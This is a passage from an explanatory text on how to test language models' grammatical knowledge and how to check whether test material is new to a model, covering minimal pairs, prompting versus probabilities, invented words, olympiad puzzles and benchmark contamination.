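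GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A much simpler model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 61.2%, so knowing familiar word combinations is not enough to do well. GPT-2 came within about two points of individual people on agreement. It did far worse than people at recognizing restrictions on questions, which rule out sentences like "Which is John fixing bikes?". Its agreement score also fell by 22 points when another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

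A high score on one type of pair can mislead. BLiMP includes pairs in which the model must choose between "that" and a question word. All the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested did fairly well when "that" was correct, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find Bill", where "who" would be wrong. They did badly when the question word was correct, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". A general preference for "that" would produce this pattern even without knowledge of the rule. Testers therefore need several types of pair for each rule, including some in which the usual choice is wrong.

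The templates used to generate BLiMP's sentences are another weakness. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for having little structural variety and often making little sense. Warstadt and colleagues accept that some are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness should cancel out.

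Word frequency doesn't always cancel out in this way. One pair contrasts "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" with "Rose wasn't boasting Mark". A model could pass because "disturbing" is the more likely word in that position, even if it hasn't learned that "boast" can't take a person as its object. BLiMP also uses mostly common words, so a model that scores well may not do as well on rare ones.

White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* by regenerating all 67 types of pair at three levels of word frequency. The rarest words occur at most about once in six million words of text, as in "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman". Across seven base models, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rarest words than with the most common. Accuracy on agreement hardly fell. The largest drops came where the model had to know something about a particular word. The ungrammatical version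 of the gasman sentence has "lolled" in place of "lugged", so the model has to know that people can lug things but can't loll them. Accuracy on that type of pair fell by about 14 points.

Some of that loss comes from the sentences. Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs, and on the types where models had got worse, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest. They also declined to choose in about a third of the cases with the rarest words, often because they didn't know the words.

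### Why the two sentences have to match

Some linguists object to using pairs. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) quotes the argument that people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a correct version beside it. The critics say that if probability reflected grammar, there should be some threshold that grammatical sentences exceed and ungrammatical ones don't.

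Hu and colleagues reply that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. Let P(m) be the probability that someone wants to express message m, ε the probability of making a grammatical error, and K the number of different errors they could make. For a correct sentence and a version with one error, their assumptions give approximately

P(correct) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(incorrect) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

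Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. P(m) cancels, so comparing the two sentences shows only the effect of the error. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable. But if the two sentences express different messages, P(m) no longer cancels, and an ungrammatical sentence whose message is more than 1,000 times as common would be more probable than the correct one.

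GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth usually write about one moon. A tester who compared these two sentences would wrongly count this as a grammatical failure.

The theory predicts that no score threshold will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well, and Hu and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Both models got about 80% of minimal pairs right. But when all the sentences were pooled, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. This is a good reason to use minimal pairs, but it doesn't show that a model can judge a single sentence, as people can. To test that, the tester has to ask the model whether the sentence is grammatical.

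### Asking the model for its judgement

Asking a model a question is easier than measuring its probabilities, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do it. But it adds task demands, such as understanding the question and answering in the right form.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct probability measurements on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. To test grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection. In one version of the prompt, they asked the model whether a single sentence, such as "Every child have studied", was a good sentence of English. In another, they showed it both sentences of a pair and asked which was better. They tried three wordings of each question.

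Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best score. Questions that showed both sentences worked better than questions that showed one, for every model that did better than chance. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar can't prove that it lacks the grammar. Other researchers had concluded from wrong answers by GPT-3 and ChatGPT that those models did lack it.

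Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the extra demands hurt weaker models more. Developmental psychologists have the same concern about young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, each in an easier and a more demanding form:

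| Ability | Lower demands | Higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (completing a grid of digits) | Choose from given answers | Write the answer |
| Reflective reasoning (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | Choose from given answers | Write the answer |
| Word prediction | Measure the probability of the last word | Ask which word comes next |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct |

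In a reflective problem, a chair and a coat might cost $13 together, with the chair costing $10 more than the coat. Many people answer that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. For the two reasoning tasks, the researchers determined the model's choice by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the given answers, so it did not have to write anything.

The gap between the two forms tended to shrink as models got larger. The trend was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). In the Pythia and OLMo families, with up to 12 billion parameters, the grammar gap stayed about the same at every size. Those models did hardly better than chance on the question about grammar, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that they knew almost no grammar.

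White and Arase's results give the size of the gap for more recent models. Each score is the average over their three levels of word frequency:

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
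| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

Asking the smallest Gemma model directly, instead of using its probabilities, lowers its score by 24 points, almost to chance. Asking large models raises the score, by up to 9 points in base models and 29 in the tuned Gemma. The old advice to trust probabilities over answers no longer holds for large models, especially the tuned Gemma. White and Arase suggest that further training fits the probabilities to dialogue, so a sentence outside a conversation may be unlikely whether or not it is grammatical.

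A tester who can use both methods should report both scores, because a poor score by one may only reflect the method. A good score by either is evidence that the model has the knowledge.

### Models with hidden probabilities

For many commercial models, only the developer can see the probabilities. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their study for this reason. Two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI also stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of the GPT-3.5 models. Outsiders can't calculate the gap between the two methods for such a model because they can use only one of them.

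The results for large open models suggest that asking a leading commercial model questions will not greatly underestimate its ability. However, in White and Arase's yes-or-no test, a model passes if "Yes" is more probable after the grammatical sentence than after the ungrammatical one, even if "Yes" is the more likely answer both times. Someone who sees only the written answers would count the second "Yes" as a mistake. Hu and Levy used this stricter marking for single sentences, under which a model that always answers "Yes" scores 50%. With a closed model, it is better to show both sentences and ask which one is correct, then repeat the question with the order reversed in case the model favours the first option.

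A correct answer also may not reveal the knowledge that a model uses when it writes. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found that asking the models directly and measuring the probabilities they assigned both gave accurate results. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, and the study found no evidence that the models could consult their own probabilities when answering. A model might therefore explain a rule of grammar correctly and still break it in its own prose. Testers who want to know whether a model writes grammatically should also check its writing.

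### Emphasis and context

BLiMP's pairs stand alone, but many choices in language depend on what came before. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested one of them, the placement of emphasis. Suppose someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?" Two possible answers are:

- Phil gave a book to the SENATOR.
- Phil gave a BOOK to the senator.

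Both are grammatical, but only the first fits the question. Moving the emphasis can also change whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to a friend, "She only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "She only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. All 17 models, which had from 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters, beat chance when Pasternak compared probabilities. Small models did much worse when he asked them to choose. The best result, 95.3% correct, came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model to choose.

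To check that the models were using the context, Pasternak also tested them on the pairs without it. Larger models still did slightly better than chance, probably because some words are more natural to emphasise than others. They scored much higher with the context, so they must have been using it. A model that knows only which sentences are well formed would therefore fail this test. Passing still requires very little reasoning, because each context is only a sentence or two long.

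### Invented words

Warstadt and colleagues warned that even a high score on grammatical agreement might depend on the words in the test, and suggested trying made-up ones. A model can't have learned from its training data how to use a word the tester has just invented. Psychologists use the same idea in the "wug test", in which a child who has just learned the word "wug" is asked for its plural.

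GPT-3's developers gave the model the definition of a made-up word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. One prompt said that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The sentence fits the meaning and uses a plural that wasn't in the prompt.

The developers tested GPT-3 on six new words and reported six successes. Nostalgebraist thought this was one of the most interesting results in the paper and was puzzled that they hadn't tried more words, since they had properly measured performance on about 40 other tasks. The six successes show that GPT-3 could use a new word, but are too few to establish how reliably, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

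A larger test could combine invented words with minimal pairs. After introducing "wug" as the name of an animal, the tester could compare the model's probabilities for "The wugs sleep" and "The wugs sleeps". No one has to judge whether a sentence is good, and a program can generate thousands of pairs. The words should include verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, since a model may handle some kinds of word better than others. Choosing words that don't resemble existing ones also helps, because a model could treat "farduddling" as a verb form based on its ending alone.

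Pasternak also tested models with invented punctuation. He generated ten strings of symbols and put them around the emphasised word, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". The models had presumably never seen these marks, and the prompt didn't explain them. All 17 models still did better than chance when he compared probabilities over 2,820 pairs, so what they had learned about emphasis was not limited to capitals and italics.

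Scores fell, and they fell more when testers compared the model's probabilities for the two sentences than when they asked it a question that showed both. Pasternak had predicted this. A model is very unlikely to write such symbols itself, so its probabilities are less reliable, but it can still read the symbols in a question. Invented words could cause the same problem, so testers should try both methods with them too.

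### Learning a language from a grammar book

A grammar-book test uses a whole language that is new to the model, rather than a single new word in a language it already knows. The tester chooses a language with few speakers and almost no text online. The prompt contains a linguist's description of the language, a word list and some translated sentences, and the model is asked to translate other sentences. The tester might score its translations by comparing them with a fluent speaker's.

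If a model translates well with the book but can't translate the language without it, prior knowledge doesn't account for the result. But this doesn't show that the model learned the grammar from the book's explanations. Suppose the book gives the translations of "The man sees the dog" and "The woman sees the cat", and the test sentence is "The man sees the cat". The model could copy the first translation and swap one noun without using any of the grammar rules.

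The tester can find out whether a model uses a grammar book's explanations or only its examples by giving it different parts of the book. One prompt contains only the explanations and word list, another only the word list and translated sentences, and a third the whole book. If the model scores as high with the second prompt as with the third, it is probably learning from the examples and getting little from the explanations. That is still a useful ability, but the tester should describe it as learning from examples. Success on test sentences that need a rule no example illustrates is the best evidence that a model can apply a written grammar.

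The book also has to fit in the prompt, and the model has to find the relevant rule among hundreds of pages, so a poor score may reflect trouble with long documents. To check this, the tester can supply only the rules and words that a sentence requires.

### Olympiad puzzles and disguised spelling

Linguistics olympiads are contests in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. *Linguini* (2024) presents a benchmark of problems from the International Linguistic Olympiad, mostly about languages with very little written material. In most cases, the problem contains all the information the model has about the language.

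A very easy puzzle of this type might use Swahili:

- *mtoto analala*: the child is sleeping
- *watoto wanalala*: the children are sleeping
- *mtu analala*: the person is sleeping

From the examples, one can work out that "the people are sleeping" is *watu wanalala*, because in the plural the *m* at the start of the noun becomes *wa* and the verb gains a *w* at the start. But a model trained on a lot of Swahili could give this answer without using the examples.

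Disguising the spelling removes that shortcut. The tester replaces each letter with another throughout the puzzle, for example *m* with *s*, *w* with *f* and *a* with *i*:

- *spepe irididi*: the child is sleeping
- *fipepe firididi*: the children are sleeping
- *spo irididi*: the person is sleeping

The answer is now *fipo firididi*. The reasoning is the same, with *s* becoming *fi* and the verb gaining an *f*, but knowing Swahili doesn't help unless the model recognizes it despite the changes. The replacements have to preserve whatever the solution depends on. For instance, if a rule treats vowels differently from consonants, vowels must be replaced with vowels. A tester can also make many versions of one puzzle so that a published answer doesn't help.

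Most published scores are for puzzles in their original spelling. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes LingOly, a benchmark with 1,133 questions from 90 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles at five levels of difficulty. Earlier work on LingOly found that models outperformed people on several types of puzzle but still struggled with multi-step reasoning when they could not rely on memory. *UNVEILING* (2025) compares ten models on olympiad puzzles. The average share of answers that exactly matched the key ranged from 7% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 41% for GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far stronger at reasoning, so the scores are useful only as history.

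If a model solves a disguised puzzle, it is very unlikely to have relied on knowledge of the language or on a memorised solution. It may still have relied on general skill at puzzles, since someone good at codes might do well with little knowledge of linguistics. A failure is harder to interpret, partly because the new spelling also changes how the tokenizer divides the words. A later section covers how to interpret a drop in score after respelling.

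### Ceilings, reasoning and the claims that remain

Leading models have largely reached the top of the scale on tests of simple agreement, where GPT-2 was already close to human accuracy in 2019, so those scores no longer separate them. BLiMP as a whole leaves more room for improvement. In White and Arase's study, seven base models averaged 79.7% on the original pairs when scored by probability. BLiMP still can't rank the models by this method, because on the new pairs, models with about 70 billion parameters did no better than models a tenth of the size.

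Grammar tests can be useful even when they don't rank models. They can show whether a small model has learned the basics, when in training it learned them, or whether a later stage of training did any harm. They can also identify constructions that a model handles poorly, and they are likely to be more informative for languages with less training data than English.

The harder tests face the opposite objection. Olympiad puzzles and grammar books separate models better because they require reasoning, but that seems to bring back the problem that language tests were meant to avoid. This is partly unavoidable, because functional competence includes reasoning by definition. It still limits what a low score can show. Most fluent English speakers would do badly in a linguistics olympiad, so a model's failure there is no evidence that its English is poor.

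The tester can reduce the problem by supplying part of the reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues did with grid puzzles when they separated finding a rule from applying it. In the Swahili puzzle, the prompt could state how to form the plural and ask only for the translation. If the model then succeeds, it had trouble finding the rule. If it still fails, it may be unable to apply a grammar rule even when given one, which is more directly relevant to its language ability.

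Each kind of test suits a different claim, and each needs a comparison to support it:

| Claim about the model | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned a rule of grammar | Minimal pairs | Other types of pair that depend on the same rule |
| It can judge whether a sentence is grammatical | Questions about sentences | Equal numbers of good and bad sentences |
| It uses context to place emphasis | Emphasis pairs | The same pairs without context |
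| It can use a word it has just met | Invented words | The same constructions with familiar words |
| It can learn a language from a description | Translation with a grammar book | Translation without the book, and with only the examples |
| It can work out the rules of an unfamiliar language | Disguised olympiad puzzles | The same puzzles with the rules supplied |

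## Checking whether test material is new to the model

A disguised puzzle or an invented word makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. The tester still has to check that the material is new to the model and that the differences from familiar material are relevant to the claim being tested.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

With small models, researchers could easily check whether test material was new because they had chosen the training data themselves. They divided a collection of examples at random, trained the model on one part and tested it on the other, so the test items were new but in-distribution. For an out-of-distribution test, they could leave out a whole category, for example by training a model on pictures of cats and dogs and testing it on horses.

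A large language model has trained on much of what people have published, and nobody has a principled way to decide what lies outside that. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary has become blurry for this reason. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for models that handle both images and text. Almost any category a tester can name has probably come up in training, and most leading developers keep their training data secret. Lin and colleagues therefore compared their test images with the published training data of open models and found very little overlap. Closed models' accuracy on the images dropped much as open models' did, which the team took as a sign that the images were unusual for closed models too. This inference is indirect, because distorted or half-hidden objects are harder to recognise even when they are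 familiar.

Researchers can be more certain that test material is new to a model if they train the model themselves. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors. A misspelt word was therefore almost certainly new to the model. They then tested larger models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with typing errors added. With errors in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But Llama learned from web text, which is full of typing errors, so such errors can't be new to it in the same sense. A drop in score therefore doesn't by itself show that material is out-of-distribution.

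### Saying what is new

Saying how a test is new is more useful than calling it out-of-distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers and sorts their experiments into six types, which test whether a model can recombine familiar elements, handle new grammatical forms, take on a new task, work in a new language, cope with a new kind of text (including text from another period), or avoid relying on accidental patterns in its training data.

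A tester can make similar distinctions for a single problem. Suppose a model has trained on many problems like "Ana buys 5 pens at £2 each. How much does she pay?" A test could be new to it in any of these respects:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic | The same calculation, but about doses of a medicine |
| Surface form | The pen problem in a disguised spelling |
| Length | A receipt with 40 purchases |
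| Combination | A discount and a currency conversion together, when each training problem had only one of them |
| Rule | The pen problem in base 9, where the answer is 11 |
| Date | A problem based on a price list published last week |

The change of rule differs from the others because it gives the same question a different right answer. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish p(x), how often a question x comes up, from p(y|x), how likely y is to be the right answer. A longer receipt changes only p(x), which they call *covariate shift*. Switching to base 9 without mentioning it changes p(y|x), which they call *label shift*, and a model that answers "10" is not making a mistake. If the question mentions base 9, it is a different question with its own right answer, so the test is fair.

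*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents, spreads simple rules over five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks. For instance, an agent might learn from one task that orders above £500 need a manager's approval and from another that overseas orders need a customs form, and then have to process an overseas order for £800. If a training task showed the whole procedure, the agent could pass by copying it, but if the training tasks were unrelated to the test, a failure would not show that the agent was unable to learn.

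GDPevo's designers wrote both sets of tasks. Testers of large models usually have no such control, and Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed their material was new. Even invented words may be familiar to a model. Psychologists have used "wug" since 1958, so a model has probably read about it many times. A tester who wants an unknown word should make up another.

### Searching the training data

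When the training data is available, the tester can search it for the test items. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports such a search for GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic problems. The developers looked for each addition problem in two written forms, one with a plus sign and an equals sign and one with the word "plus", and found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. A similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems.

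These searches must have missed some sums. For example, "200 people came on Saturday and 150 on Sunday, so 350 in all" contains an addition in neither of the two forms. But GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, and if it had memorised all of those, the search would have missed more than 90 for every one it found. GPT-3 also scored higher on three-digit subtraction (94%) than on addition (80%), although the search found fewer subtractions. If it had been recalling memorised answers, we would expect it to score higher on addition.

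The developers also noted that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was calculating. This evidence is weaker, because a model that had memorised only the sums of single digits and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

GPT-3's developers checked tests made of ordinary text by searching for any run of 13 words that a test item shared with the training data. They had meant to delete all such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they scored the model again on only the items without a match. A quarter of the benchmarks had matches in more than half their items, yet most scores hardly changed. Some matches were false alarms. The search flagged over 90% of the items in three reading tests, but in every case the developers inspected, the training data contained the passage without the questions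 and answers.

A search of this kind can also miss a copy completely if someone has reworded it. These two invented problems have the same solution but no run of even three words in common:

- A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 8 each afternoon. How many does she sell in a week?
- Every day a shop gets rid of a dozen loaves before noon and eight after it. What is its seven-day total?

Developers still use such searches. *K2-Horizon*'s developers checked all its training data against 208 benchmarks for shared runs of eight tokens, and found overlaps in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. They acknowledge that this method can't find paraphrased or translated items. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports no shared runs of 13 words between its main benchmarks and the tasks in the model's latest round of training, but that comparison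 left out the text from earlier rounds. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares meaning as well as wording, which is easier for its 1,535 training tasks than for trillions of tokens of web text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even if a developer deletes every copy of a question, fragments of the solution and discussions of it may remain.

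### Finding reworded copies in open data

A few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can search it more thoroughly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and a random 1% of its pre-training data. They used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They picked the training texts with embeddings closest to each test item's, then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. They call pairs that meet this criterion *semantic duplicates*.

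They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the usual filters, including the search for runs of 13 words, would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected that error.

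The definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain. The MBPP result may be due more to common exercises like this than to leaked test problems. Judging errors could also raise the count. With 100 candidate pairs per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted one pair in 100 would flag 63% of problems that had no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs to reduce these errors. Their judge also missed some real duplicates, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

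Their next experiment used MuSR, a set of stories, such as murder mysteries, that a model has to reason about. Olmo 3 originally scored 66%. After training on semantic duplicates of half the items, it scored about 86% on both halves. This undermines the check that GPT-3's developers used. If they had scored this model on only the items without duplicates, its score would have stayed at about 86%, and they would have concluded that contamination had no effect, when it had added about 20 points.

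In a more realistic version, the 10,000 training examples included four duplicates of each item in one half, and scores on the other half rose by 10 or 11 points in three models. However, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that rate of duplication from MBPP. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the rate is probably too high for tests with less ordinary material.

### Tests newer than the model

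A tester who can't see the training data can use items written after the developer collected it. The benchmark MathArena, for example, uses questions from new mathematics contests. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) object in *BEYONDBENCH* that the supply of such questions is limited. The AIME exam produces only 30 questions a year. If a model gets 24 of them right, its true accuracy could be from about 61% to 92%, at a 95% confidence level. The questions also stop being new once developers train later models on them.

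A test can overlap with a model's training data even if it was released later. PIQA, a test of everyday knowledge about physical objects, came out after GPT-3's training data was collected, and the test's answers were secret. But some of the web pages used to write PIQA were in that data. The developers' search for overlaps flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3's score fell by 3 points when those items were removed. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop. The developers therefore suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, but they couldn't prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

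### Rewriting an old test

Contest questions vary in difficulty from year to year, so a model may do worse on new ones only because they are harder. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by creating GSM1k, a new test as similar as possible to GSM8K, the collection of school word problems.

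People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, using examples from GSM8K as a guide. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further review, the team removed more problems to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

Several checks suggest that the two tests are about equally hard:

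- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both. This check is weaker, because such old models solve few problems of this kind.

Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a gap didn't mean that a model could only recite answers.

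Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models with larger gaps had memorised GSM8K. For each model, they calculated how readily it would produce the text of the test problems:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a problem, p is the probability the model gives it after the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters. A model that has memorised a problem gives each next token a higher probability, so the result is closer to zero. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was only moderate (rank correlation 0.36).

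Some models didn't fit the pattern, and they show that a leak is neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score. One version of Mistral had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low value. Its developers had trained it with a reward signal based on synthetic data, which Zhang and colleagues suspect passed on GSM8K's solution methods without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but hardly any gap.

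A small gap between a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores also doesn't show that the model is good at unfamiliar mathematics. Someone who has practised thousands of school word problems should do equally well on both, because GSM1k's problems are new but of the same kind.

### Problems generated by a program

A program can produce new problems much faster than people can. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models with BeyondBench, a benchmark that generates 44 kinds of task, from arithmetic to Sudoku. A solver checks that each problem has a solution and lists them all if there are several, so models don't lose marks for unexpected right answers, as some did on the letter-string analogies. The benchmark also leaves out problems whose solutions would be too long for the model's output limit.

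According to Srivastava and colleagues, each task has more than 10^15 possible problems. If a model's training data contained 10^12 of them, a newly generated problem would have at most a one in 1,000 chance (10^12 / 10^15) of being among them.

This argument works well for long sums, since there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, but it is less convincing for some puzzles, because the count includes versions that differ only in their labels. For the Tower of Hanoi, the program varies the number of disks from 3 to 12, the starting position and the names of the pegs, and Srivastava and colleagues count more than 10^18 problems. But n disks can be arranged on three pegs in only 3^n legal ways, so all these sizes together have only about 800,000 starting positions, and renaming the pegs makes the text new without changing the solution.

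On the hardest group of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 33%. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method rules out only the recall of exact problems. They count a general method learned from similar puzzles as real learning, which the benchmark is meant to measure. This is reasonable for a claim that the model can solve Sudoku, but it isn't enough for a claim about reasoning in unfamiliar situations, because Sudoku is a very familiar puzzle.

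### Private tests

Another option is to keep the test items secret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that developers can still gain information by testing against the same hidden set repeatedly. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and submits them all to a private test of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 78% through luck alone. The developer can publish that score without having seen the questions, but the same version would probably score about 70% on a new set.

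Exact scores can also reveal answers. If a contestant resubmits a list of answers with only the answer to question 17 changed, a higher score shows that the new answer is correct. Organisers can make this harder by limiting the number of submissions, rounding the scores and replacing questions regularly.

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, as Zhang and colleagues had to do with GSM1k. They thought developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept a few finished problems in reserve in case some did. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025. Once it is public, it can enter training data like any other test. The section on independent validation covers who should hold a private test.

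### New problems of a practised type

Developers know which benchmarks attract attention and can train a model on thousands of similar problems without using any of the test items. Puzzles that a program can generate and mark are as convenient for training as for testing. A type of puzzle that was unfamiliar to one generation of models can therefore be routine for the next, even if every puzzle in the test is new.

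Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice matters. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report adding material such as instructions and question-answering exercises to pre-training. They fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

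A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, cₑ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. α sets how fast accuracy rises after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers trained all the models on the same large set of relevant exercises, it fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

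Leaked questions probably don't explain the original advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the testers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer. The newer models did better when the testers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the answers listed. Only the format had changed, so the newer models had probably had more practice with multiple choice.

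Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in models trained for mathematical reasoning. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel gave the base and fine-tuned models the same extra training, first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions, counting each model's most frequent answer to a question as correct. This almost eliminated the gap. In a separate check, models did about as well on questions they had not practised as on those they had, so they weren't just learning particular answers. But models that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead, which suggests that some kinds of further training do more than make a model familiar with the task.

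Unfamiliarity can also make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly on a benchmark of hospital cases at first, but about as well as doctors after practice. If a tester wants to know whether a model can diagnose patients, an unusual question format is another task demand. It is therefore a mistake to make a test as strange as possible unless the tester wants to measure how well the model handles unfamiliar material.

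To find out whether practice has inflated a score, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a second test of the same ability. If a model improves on one test but not the other, it has probably learned something specific to the first. For example, Olmo 3 did no better on another set of detective stories after training on copies of MuSR. This is weak evidence, because the model had scored only slightly above chance on those stories before the training. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did teach it something more general, since its score on a different programming test rose from 55% to 67%.

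### Whether useful work needs new material

Some researchers think testers worry too much about novelty, because if developers can train models on every common task, the models can be useful without coping well with anything unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own study and accept that it is valid. They reply that anyone who takes this approach should say so, and that even perfect performance on problems between known examples may not be the same as handling new kinds of problem.

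For a company choosing a model to process invoices, the objection is largely right. The best test is a random sample of the company's own invoices, with the usual mix of suppliers and formats. It doesn't matter if the model was trained on millions of similar invoices, because that training will help just as much with future ones. A test full of bizarre invoices would be less informative.

Even so, the individual invoices should be new to the model. If it has trained on the correct entries for some of them, its score will overstate how well it will handle next month's invoices. The company could use last week's invoices, and it should take another sample if its suppliers or forms change.

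A representative sample is less useful for testing whether a model can handle unfamiliar material. A thousand everyday translations from French, for example, would not show whether a model could learn a language it had never seen.

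## Reading a drop in score on altered problems

A model that has learned a general method should do about as well on an altered problem as on the familiar one, while a model that relies on remembered answers, or on shortcuts that fit only the familiar version, should do worse. Testers therefore often take a drop in score as a sign of memorisation. But a score can also drop by chance, or because the altered problems are harder, the instructions are unclear, or the new version adds a demand such as unfamiliar notation.

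### Addition in base 9

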